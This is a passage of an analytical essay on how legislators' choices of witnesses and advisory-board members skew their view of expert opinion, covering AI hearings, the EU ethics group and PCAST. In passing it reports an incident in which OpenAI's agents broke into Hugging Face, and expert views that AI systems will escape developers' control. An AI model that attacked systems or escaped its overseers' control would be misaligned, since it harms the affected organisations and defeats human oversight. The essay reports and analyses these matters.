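In this model, how far a study moves a policymaker's belief depends on its successes minus its failures. In one setting that Weatherall and colleagues used, there are 20 scientists, each study has ten trials, and the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time. If all 20 scientists test the new treatment, an average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, for a score of +1. By chance, however, about 26% of the studies are misleading, with more failures than successes, and these score about −3 on average. In an average round, a policymaker who listens to ten scientists receives +10 from them and about −16 from the propagandist, who passes on about five misleading studies. The policymaker therefore ends the round further from the truth, even though every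 study was real.

Listening to all 20 scientists would add +20 and outweigh the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that policymakers were harder to deceive when they listened to more scientists. Larger studies also helped. With 100 trials per study in the same setting, an average study scores +10 and the misleading ones total only about −16, so listening to two scientists is enough. Having more scientists in the field did not always help. If there were 50 scientists and policymakers still listened to only ten people, the propagandist would have more misleading studies to use, totaling about −40 per round, but policymakers would hear no more evidence directly.

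If the propagandist has more influence than the scientists, each additional round of debate before the scientists agree moves policymakers further from the truth.

Some of the effect comes from double counting, because a policymaker may hear about a misleading study from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without this repetition and found the same pattern, but the propagandist had less influence, especially on policymakers who listened to many scientists. In the setting above, the policymaker who listened to ten scientists would then move slightly towards the truth, and the propagandist would prevail only over those who listened to eight or fewer.

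Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who supplied all the policymakers' information and tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth because studies favouring the better treatment were slightly stronger on average, but they moved more slowly. With ten trials per study and a 55% success rate, the journalist's two results together contain on average about 0.5 more successes than failures, compared with 2 more for two results chosen at random.

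Weatherall and colleagues present their model as a demonstration that selective sharing could work, to be combined with the historical evidence that the tobacco industry used it. The model cannot show that the strategy delayed tobacco regulation. Its simulated policymakers also trust everything they hear, while real ones may discount material from an interested party. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could look for sources whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's, but note that some sensible-looking rules for discounting sources lead to lasting polarisation.

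An interest group could apply the same method to witnesses. If 30% of a profession of 1,000 people doubt the majority view, there are 300 sincere doubters, more than enough to fill every seat at every hearing. The group only has to recommend them, without paying or coaching anyone.

### When one discipline should count for more

Calculating distortion requires choosing the weights *π*, which means deciding whose opinion counts. Surveys on climate change show that counting every member of a profession equally can be a mistake.

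In 2009 a survey asked Earth scientists whether human activity contributes significantly to changes in global temperature. Respondents named their own area of expertise, so the survey recorded discipline, not sector. About 80% of all respondents agreed, according to *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, a summary from Louisiana State University. Agreement was 47% among economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, and 64% among meteorologists. Of the 77 respondents who both specialised in climate science and published mainly on climate change, 97% agreed.

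A panel of two economic geologists and one meteorologist would have had an expected agreement of 53%, and a panel of three climate specialists 97%. If the reference group is all Earth scientists, the first panel understates agreement by 27 points and the second overstates it by 17. If the reference group is climate specialists, the second panel is accurate and the first understates agreement by 44 points. Choosing witnesses from one discipline gave a more accurate picture in this case, provided that the specialists were the better judges.

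Later evidence supports the specialists. In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey in 2019 with a stricter question, whether the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Overall, 91% of respondents agreed, as did 98.7% of the 153 independently confirmed climate experts and all of those who had each published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years. Economic geologists and meteorologists had been the most doubtful ten years earlier. Agreement had since risen by 37 points to 84% among economic geologists and by 27 points to 91% among meteorologists, although some of the change may reflect who replied to each survey.

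The specialists' opinions were a useful reference because the researchers identified specialists by what they studied and published, not by what they concluded. One critic of the climate surveys cited 7% agreement, but that figure came from a subgroup chosen from people who had already expressed an unconvinced position, so it could only reflect the opinion used to select them.

### Who is an expert on the risks of AI

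The climate surveys suggest asking whether AI safety researchers are more like climate specialists or a subgroup chosen for its opinions. A hearing with many of them corrects the profession's general opinion in the first case and distorts it in the second.

The answer depends partly on what expertise is. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines a field by a set of questions, which may be much narrower than an academic discipline. An expert has enough relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret it. Ballantyne calls people epistemic trespassers when they pass judgement in a field where they lack either the evidence or the skill. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, a claim that medical studies did not support.

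By this definition, skill in machine learning qualifies a person to judge how far current training methods can go, but not how many jobs AI will destroy or how governments will react to an accident. A catastrophe would require that somebody build a dangerously capable system, that the system act against its makers' wishes, and that companies and governments fail to stop it. Machine learning is relevant to the first two conditions, and computer security, economics, law and political science are relevant to the third. Ballantyne calls questions that need evidence or skills from several fields "hybridized". Most people who answer them lack expertise in at least one of the fields, so he recommends that they be less confident, but not that they stop investigating.

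Two replies defend people who cross these boundaries. In his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith asks who decides which group owns a question, and argues that Ballantyne ignored the benefits of outsiders' contributions. On AI risk, machine-learning researchers and safety researchers could each claim to own the question. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that outsiders often have relevant skills and evidence, more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified outsider must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the existing debate very seriously.

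Field's survey suggests that many academics have not followed the existing debate, since 70% of them had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Field concludes that experts in developing AI are not necessarily experts in AI safety, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who are not necessarily cybersecurity experts. Safety researchers, in turn, were slightly less familiar with technical concepts in machine learning. In the climate surveys, agreement rose with knowledge of the subject, but in AI, knowledge of the safety literature is associated with more concern about catastrophe and knowledge of machine learning with slightly less.

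Field's measure of expertise also has a weakness. It used safety terms taken from reviews of the safety literature, so it measured contact with one research community. Somebody who rejected that community's starting assumptions, or had studied the same problem under another name, would score low. Respondents also rated their own familiarity with the terms, and Field did not test what they knew. The abstract is also wrong that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, because 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

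Safety researchers may also have selected themselves, since most of Field's group came from a fellowship whose applicants presumably already took the subject seriously. That does not show that they are wrong, since doctors who choose to study cancer also believe it is dangerous. But most of the sceptical disciplines later accepted climate specialists' conclusions, and no comparable shift has yet happened for safety researchers.

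Their critics may have selected themselves in the same way. People who want to build advanced AI may choose to work in companies that build it, and their income then depends on that work continuing. In Field's survey, opinions about technical facts correlated with policy preferences. On a scale where 5 is strong agreement, respondents who thought AGI should be developed soon averaged 3.4 on the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who thought AGI should never be built averaged 1.8. Either group may have based its policy preference on its view of the facts, or the reverse.

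Goldman distinguishes experts from people who merely have the reputation. He defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, more than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. Ballantyne's definition is more lenient, since he counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day even though many of Newton's views were wrong. Nobody yet knows who is right about AI catastrophe, so a legislator cannot yet use Goldman's definition to identify the experts on that question. The legislator can still apply Ballantyne's by asking who has studied the evidence and has the skills to interpret it.

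Goldman compares a novice choosing between experts with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. A legislator can similarly check whether an AI expert has worked on the particular question, such as how systems behave when operators try to shut them down, and whether the expert's earlier predictions came true. But a good record on one question, such as company leaders' record on the pace of AI progress, may not carry over to another.

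None of these tests determines how much weight each group should have. The table shows how the choice of weights changes the distortion for two of the panels built from Field's averages. A positive number means that the panel rates the claim that the risks are overstated more favourably than the reference group does.

| Reference group | Its average rating | Two industry staff, one academic | Three safety researchers, two academics |
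|---|---|---|---|
| The survey's own mix | 3.15 | +0.32 | −0.90 |
| The three groups weighted equally | 2.80 | +0.67 | −0.55 |
| Safety researchers only | 1.57 | +1.90 | +0.68 |

The panel with three safety researchers is more alarmed than the survey's own mix of respondents but less alarmed than safety researchers alone. The panel of industry staff and an academic is less alarmed than all three reference groups, and the gap ranges from about a third of a point to nearly two points.

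## How legislators choose witnesses for AI hearings

Witnesses can testify before a committee of the US Congress only by invitation, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with non-partisan analysis. The committee's chair has the most say over who is invited, so one politician and a small staff largely decide how many experts of each kind testify. They may want to learn about a subject, but they may also want to build support for a bill or attract press coverage.

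### The chair's choice and the minority's right

Committee staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that committees generally try to hear a range of views but may choose witnesses who all share one. Staff can also arrange the order so that one witness answers another, or place a celebrity where the press will notice. The procedure does not require anyone to find out how opinion in a profession is divided.

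In both chambers, a majority of a committee's minority-party members can demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses they choose, although the Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee. The House rule dates from a 1970 law. A joint committee that advocated the rule in its 1966 report described hearings as normally presenting "both sides of the issue". The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls the rule a "backstop" that members rarely invoke, because the majority usually agrees to invite some of the minority's witnesses. The chair still sets the day and place of any extra hearing, and the majority can add more days for its own witnesses.

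The minority party usually chooses fewer witnesses than the majority. Some House committees let it choose a third of the witnesses and others let it choose one per panel, according to *Committee Hearings* (2011), a House Rules Committee Democrats training sheet for members. Under the one-witness rule, the majority chooses three of the witnesses on a panel of four.

That split doesn't depend on expert opinion. Suppose 90% of a field accepts a claim, the two parties take opposite sides on it, and each invites only experts who agree with its side. On a four-person panel, one witness will reject the claim if the party that accepts it runs the committee, and three will if the other party does. An election could therefore triple the number of witnesses who reject the claim without any expert changing their mind. If both parties want the same kind of witness, such as the heads of well-known companies,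 the minority's right to invite witnesses adds no variety.

Select committees in the British House of Commons usually begin an inquiry with a public call for written evidence, which anyone can answer. The committee still chooses whom to question in person, but the published submissions show who else wanted to be heard. The submissions are not a representative sample of a profession's views either, because people with a stake in the outcome have the most reason to write.

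### Sixty years of witness lists

The largest study of who testifies before Congress, Ban, Park and You's *How Are Politicians Informed?*, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. It sorts the 732,021 witnesses with known affiliations into 18 types. The table combines some of the smaller types.

| Affiliation | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| Companies, trade associations and farm groups | 17.0% |
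| State and local government, including schools | 11.6% |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations, such as veterans' groups | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Non-profits | 7.5% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |
| All others | 8.9% |

These are sectors rather than disciplines, and university professors are in the same row as think-tank analysts. Ban and colleagues used affiliation because committees can easily see it, while ideology and expertise are hard to measure for so many witnesses.

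Hearings in these records had about ten witnesses on average. Recent hearings on AI have typically had three or four, few enough that the witnesses could all agree by chance even if experts in the field were divided.

Ban and colleagues then asked when committees call witnesses who supply analysis. They expected this to depend on party interest and tested three conditions using House hearings on legislation and policy.

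One factor in whom committees invite is whether the hearing concerns a particular bill. Without a bill, committees invited larger shares of federal officials, researchers from think tanks and universities, and company representatives. With a bill, they invited more witnesses, and larger shares came from unions, trade associations and membership associations. The mix of witness types was also more varied, which Ban and colleagues measured as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each type. This measure is 0 for four witnesses of one type and 0.75 for four witnesses of four types. They suggest that committees first learn about a subject and later want to know who will support or oppose a specific proposal.

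A legislator who follows an issue from the first hearing to the final bill will hear from different people along the way. If the researchers they hear from early on agree, and the lobbyists they hear from later disagree with one another, the legislator may conclude that a consensus has broken down, even if the researchers still agree.

Witness selection also depends on whether the House majority and the president belong to the same party. When they did not, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, from an average of 9.3%. The share of officials fell on issues the president had emphasised in State of the Union addresses and hardly fell on others. Committees seem to replace officials who answer to a rival president with outside experts.

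The third is how much help committees have in finding experts. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies, and the House's new Republican majority eliminated its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with the other committees before and after. The share of the two committees' witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% relative to the average before the change, which was 7.3%. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that the office's staff had helped committees find suitable scientists and sort through competing opinions.

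That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from two committees and one event. House Republicans cut committee staff in the same year, and anything else that changed for those two committees in 1995 would look like an effect of losing the office.

The type of witness affects the content of testimony less than the categories suggest. Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts. Officials and researchers used the largest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives used the smallest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The word counts don't measure whether the analysis was right, so the gap in quality may be larger.

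In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye studied hearings from 1969 to 2021 and distinguished academics from think tanks. He counted as academics only researchers at the most research-intensive universities, excluding presidents, deans and other administrators. These academics appeared at 21% of hearings and made up 18% of the witnesses at those hearings. To measure how new an issue was, he compared each hearing's summary with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. He measured how many of its words had never appeared before, how often its words had already been used, and how much its meaning differed from that of recent hearings.

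By all three measures, academics' share of the seats shrank as the issue became familiar, while the shares of think tanks and federal agencies grew. Dye's explanation is that universities reward original research whether or not politicians want it, so academics have often studied a problem before it reaches Congress. Think tanks and agencies depend on being useful to politicians, so they wait until an issue looks likely to last.

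Unfamiliar subjects raise academics' share of witnesses modestly in most hearings. For the House science committee, where academics are common, Dye predicted a share about six percentage points higher when the subject was one standard deviation less familiar than average than when it was one standard deviation more familiar. Academics hold about 4% of the seats across all hearings, and at that level the same effect is one to two points.

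Dye's result also makes the finding on bills harder to interpret, because Ban and colleagues put universities and think tanks in a single category, where a rise in one could hide a fall in the other. If AI follows the pattern Dye found, legislators will hear from fewer professors and more policy analysts as the subject becomes routine, even if "researchers" as a whole remain the same share of witnesses.

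### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all 15 hours of testimony. She listed the witnesses with their affiliations and the interest each represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote notes on the ideas about AI that participants shared.

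Leach describes the participants in her abstract as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and in her text she counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants". But her methods section and appendix both give a total of 21 witnesses. The number of industry witnesses in the appendix depends on who counts as industry.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
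| Those labelled only "tech industry" | 8 | 38% |
| Also Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, labelled both academia and industry | 10 | 48% |
| Also three with past or mixed industry ties | 13 | 62% |

Leach's ten probably include Marcus and Bengio. Leaving out New Hampshire's secretary of state and the four witnesses at the journalism hearing would give sixteen witnesses, but that may be a coincidence. Her figure of 62.5% matches the full list only if the industry's total includes people such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and appeared at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". A former employee may be among a company's sharpest critics, so counting such people towards the industry's total does little to show which side the panel favoured.

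Industry was the largest group by any of these counts, but its share varied between hearings. Three of the four witnesses on election deepfakes ran AI companies. The witnesses on journalism were two media trade associations, a publisher and a journalism professor, with nobody from a technology company. None of the 21 witnesses represented a labour union. Only three had a listed title or school that names a field: Stuart Russell in computer science, Woodrow Hartzog in law and Jeff Jarvis in journalism.

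Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up, sometimes without the witnesses' caveats. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of tools that might one day help cure cancer. The idea also came from outside industry. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

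The second idea was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Yet Russell and Bengio had both signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said he did not think it would happen. He was judging what was politically likely, and the witnesses still disagreed about whether a pause was desirable.

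Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies develop AI in line with American values and must stay ahead of China. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than the technology itself.

Leach writes as a critic of the industry. She draws on theories of how powerful groups shape what others see as their own interests, and she looked for ideas that rested on industry's framing or on older visions of progress. She did not report how many witnesses endorsed or rejected each idea, so readers cannot tell what share of a panel held it. She also argues that AI models copy rather than learn, and that AI will never match the industry's promises. That position is hard to maintain given the progress in mathematics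 that Todd describes, but this does not affect her list of witnesses.

The study also does not establish that senators got these ideas from the witnesses. Leach presents Senator Cory Booker as repeating Dally's image of the genie, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Both may have picked up an already common phrase.

### The AI Insight Forums

During the same period, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a separate series of nine private meetings, the AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives and other guests. After the first, in September 2023, Schumer told reporters that he had asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every person had raised a hand.

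The unanimous show of hands for a government role in regulating AI establishes very little about what experts think, because Senator Schumer had invited the people who voted. They also voted in front of him and one another, which makes dissent awkward. The question was so broad that a chief executive who wanted federal rules to override stricter state laws could raise a hand alongside an advocate who wanted to ban some uses of AI. At most, the vote showed that nobody in the room wanted to be seen opposing any government role. That was politically useful to Schumer, who was seeking support from both parties for legislation.

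The forums' guests settled little. According to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), the forums led to a report that emphasised new funding for AI and contained little about guardrails. Bills on deceptive election content, high-risk systems and personal data failed to become law.

Hickok and Rotenberg lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings to the public. They argue that secrecy contributed to the bills' failure because neither the press nor voters understood the proposals. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and Hickok and Rotenberg offer no evidence that would separate the effects of the two. Their point about the record is better supported, because the Senate has released no comprehensive account of the discussions. Outsiders depend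 largely on participants' descriptions and a list compiled by the news site Tech Policy Press.

Closed meetings can also lean towards experts who warn of catastrophe. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. The announced speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Given Hinton's and Tegmark's warnings, a show of hands there on a much more alarming question would probably have been unanimous too.

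### Five hearings in 2025 and 2026

More recent witness lists show how much the panel depends on a hearing's topic. The table covers five hearings for which the names and titles of at least four witnesses are available, so it is an illustration rather than a sample. The lists come from *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025), *AI at a Crossroads* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), and *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (House Science Committee, 2026). For the Senate hearing in September 2026, the table uses four witnesses identified from their own testimony and news reports, and there may have been others.

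A witness's sector is the type of organisation listed with their name, with trade bodies counted as industry. If the witness list gives no employer, or one whose type is not obvious, the sector is recorded as unclear. Adam Thierer testified twice, and his employer the first time, the R Street Institute, determines his sector both times. A witness's discipline is the field named in their title or department, if there is one.

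| Hearing | University | Think tank, non-profit or research group | Industry | Unclear | Disciplines named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (House, April 2025) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Computer science |
| AI at a Crossroads (House, September 2025) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Law (two) |
| The AI Security Landscape (House, June 2026) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | None |
| Rogue AI (Senate, September 2026) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Law |
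| Innovation at Work (House, December 2026) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Mathematics |

Of the 20 witnesses, eight worked for think tanks, non-profits or research groups, five for industry and four for universities. None was a federal official, although officials make up a quarter of witnesses in the long-run data. Only five had a title that named a discipline: three in law, one in computer science and one in mathematics. None had a title in economics, though some of the other 15 may have trained as economists.

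Researchers may be able to recover the missing information on witnesses' disciplines. According to the 2011 training sheet from the House Rules Committee Democrats, House rules required witnesses from outside government to submit a curriculum vitae. A researcher with those documents could code what witnesses studied as well as where they worked.

Ban and colleagues' scheme would put all four witnesses at the DeepSeek hearing in one category, think tanks and universities, and score the panel's variety at 0. But Julia Stoyanovich was a professor of computer science, while the other three held policy posts at the R Street Institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Institute for Progress. That difference matters a good deal for a question about how DeepSeek's model worked.

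Three of the four identified witnesses at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) hearing led organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour or forecast AI's future. Marius Hobbhahn ran Apollo Research, Daniel Kokotajlo ran the AI Futures Project, and Chris Painter ran METR (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The fourth, Paul Ohm, was a law professor at Georgetown. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses "mostly agreed" that advanced systems will get beyond their developers' control.

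That agreement is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think, because most of the witnesses were safety researchers, whose views on catastrophe differ most from everyone else's. Forecasts differ too. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AGI, a related but different milestone, much later.

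The subcommittee still had good reasons for its choice. The hearing followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and people who test AI agents know more about such incidents than most professors do. The subcommittee had also tried to hear the other side. Its chair, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senate committees can subpoena witnesses but do so mostly in investigations, so a company can shape a panel by declining to appear.

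Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley using the hearing to call for new regulation, against the views of much of his party. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy were planning a bill to make developers liable for their agents' attacks. Ban and colleagues' method would classify a hearing with no bill formally attached as one held to learn about a subject, even though the chair had largely made up his mind, so their measure of a committee's intentions will misclassify some hearings.

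Two months later, a House science subcommittee held "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". Its witnesses were a co-founder of the drug company Generate:Biomedicines, the heads of Rhodium Scientific and A11yVets, and the mathematician Terence Tao. The title presented AI as already improving lives, and no witness came from an organisation that studies AI's dangers. A legislator who attended only this hearing and one who attended only "Rogue AI" could form very different ideas of what concerns experts, although Republicans chaired both.

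One subcommittee's witness lists also closely resemble the three-to-one split that the House's customs for dividing witness seats would produce. In June 2026 the House cybersecurity subcommittee heard from Google, the security company Corridor, the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry body, and one policy analyst from outside industry. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces a hearing of the same subcommittee for 10 December with two company officers, the director of an industry coalition and a fellow of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies. The lists do not record which party asked for each witness, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

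Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, so different people will invite witnesses to its hearings. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports a proposal for a committee devoted to AI. The new chairs will probably call a different mix of witnesses, even if expert opinion stays the same.

### Whether a hearing should mirror expert opinion

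A committee chair could defend these choices on the grounds that hearings exist to bring interests and arguments before legislators, not to sample opinion. A senator about to vote on a bill needs to know which groups it would hurt and how hard they would fight it. Ban and colleagues found that committees invite unions and associations to hearings of this kind, and the researchers consider the political information these groups bring useful to legislators. A panel chosen to reflect computer scientists' views would be a poor way to learn what newspaper publishers want from AI companies, so the subcommittee was right to invite publishers and broadcasters to its hearing on journalism.

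Legislators do not rely on hearings alone. Dye notes that staff prepare briefing papers and draw together the testimony, and that members who missed a hearing can consult the public record.

This defence works best for questions about interests and values, where each witness speaks for a known group. It is weaker for factual questions and forecasts. Whether AI agents will escape their developers' control does not depend on who has a stake in the answer, and readers who are told that the witnesses mostly agreed may treat them as a representative sample. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) describes a politicised flow of information that can "both illuminate and distort" policymaking.

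Witness lists do little to help legislators tell whether a witness is there to offer expertise or represent an interest. A professor invited for technical knowledge, a chief executive invited to defend a company and an advocate invited by the minority party are all listed by name and title. A chair could remove much of the ambiguity by explaining in the opening remarks why the committee chose each witness and whether most of the witness's colleagues would agree with them.

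The defence also depends on the public being able to see which interests are represented. House committees must hold their hearings in public unless they vote to close them, so a journalist can report when three of four witnesses come from one industry. At the Insight Forums, the press could not watch the discussion or question the show of hands.

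## How governments fill advisory boards on AI

A single authority, such as a president, a minister or the European Commission, appoints all the members of an advisory board, so the political opposition has no seats to fill. The members may work together for months or years and usually sign one agreed text, whereas witnesses at a hearing speak individually. Readers can see who signed the text but rarely how many members objected to a particular sentence. The text therefore looks more like a consensus than testimony at a hearing does, whether or not the members, or their professions, agree.

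### What "fairly balanced" means in American law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most boards through which outsiders advise the US government. It covers committees with at least one member from outside the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. The Act also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence on the advice by the appointing authority or special interests.

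"Points of view" suggests a balance of opinions, while the reference to the committee's work suggests a balance of skills. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, adds a balance of interests by telling agencies in its long-standing rules to consider people who are affected or interested as well as those who are qualified. In *Preparing Membership Balance Plans*, GSA also asks agencies to write a plan for each committee they set up.

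The aims of balancing a board by viewpoint, discipline and interest can conflict. Five machine-learning professors who disagree about the dangers of AI all come from the same discipline. An engineer, a lawyer and an economist bring different disciplines, but if they work for the same AI company, the board is not balanced by interest. Giving each viewpoint the same number of seats can also create false balance.

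The fair balance requirement is hard to enforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) that many agencies did not systematically collect information on prospective members' views. Walters writes in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that courts have generally either refused to rule on balance or deferred heavily to the government, because they could find no usable standard in the statute. The National Academies also note that the Act applies the requirement to committees that the president or an agency creates only "to the extent" it is applicable, without defining that extent.

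### The EU expert group and its "red lines"

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, who spent nine months writing the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019. That week, one of the members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. By his count, the group had four ethicists, and the other 48 members came from politics, universities, civil society and above all industry. Companies and trade associations held close to half the seats, and Google, IBM and SAP all had staff in the group.

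Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The list included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, first asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Many industry representatives, and others who wanted a positive vision of AI, then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published text uses "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger wrote that three of the red lines had disappeared and the rest had been weakened. He still considered the Guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

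Other evidence supports him. Three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines were left and that industry dominated the Guidelines. Ursula Pachl, who represented consumer organisations in the group, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. A section on long-term risks also disappeared. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he is not an independent witness because he had helped Metzinger draft text that the group did not use.

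Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch, but in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she praised the Guidelines as the outcome of a "very diverse" group with members from all types of backgrounds. That answers the complaint about membership but not the one about the red lines. The disagreement was also partly about the purpose of such a group. If the Commission wanted a text that companies would follow voluntarily, it had reason to include them and to agree to wording they could accept. But the public then received a negotiated settlement presented as the work of an expert group.

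Discipline only partly explains the dispute. Metzinger describes opposition that came mostly from people with a commercial interest, whatever they had studied. His partner on the red lines worked in machine learning for a company, and his main public ally represented consumers. Replacing ten company employees with ten ethicists would probably have produced a stricter text, but it would have changed both the members' disciplines and their employers, so it would not have shown which mattered.

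A board member's employer is also an imperfect guide to their interests. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. The digital-rights group Access Now, which had a seat and pressed for red lines, received some money from technology companies.

Some of the red lines returned in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which bans certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. A reader who took the 2019 text as the limit of what experts would support would have underestimated the support for prohibitions.

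### The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

President Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in January 2025. It can have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). The first 13 appointments came in March 2026 and are listed in Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all are current or former chief executives of major technology companies. The appointees include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin.

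Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* compares the Council with its predecessors. The figures leave out the chairs.

| Council | Members | Academic researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump's second term, first appointments | 13 | 1 | 8% |

The one academic is John Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics who once led Google's work on building a quantum computer.

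Counting the same 13 people by the subject of their degrees gives a different picture.

| Field of degree | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 3 |
| Electrical engineering | 2 |
| Nuclear engineering or plasma physics | 2 |
| Physics or astrophysics | 2 |
| Finance and law | 1 |
| No completed degree | 3 |

Nine of the 13 members trained in science or engineering, and Brin, Huang and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The Council is lopsided by sector and has plenty of technical knowledge, but it lacks experts from whole fields outside engineering and physics. The White House said the Council would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, yet none of the 13 is a labour economist, and none represents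 a union. The Council falls short of "fairly balanced" if that means a balance of interests or of the disciplines its task requires. It is harder to say whether it falls short on viewpoint, because nobody has asked the members a common set of questions.

The appointments can be defended. Executives know what their companies are building, and in Todd's comparison of forecasts, company leaders predicted AI's recent progress better than most experts did. The president is also entitled to choose his own advisers, and one expert told Scientific American that the Council's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities. But if it does, the Council's recommendations are poor evidence of what American scientists think, even though they come from the government's leading science advisory body.

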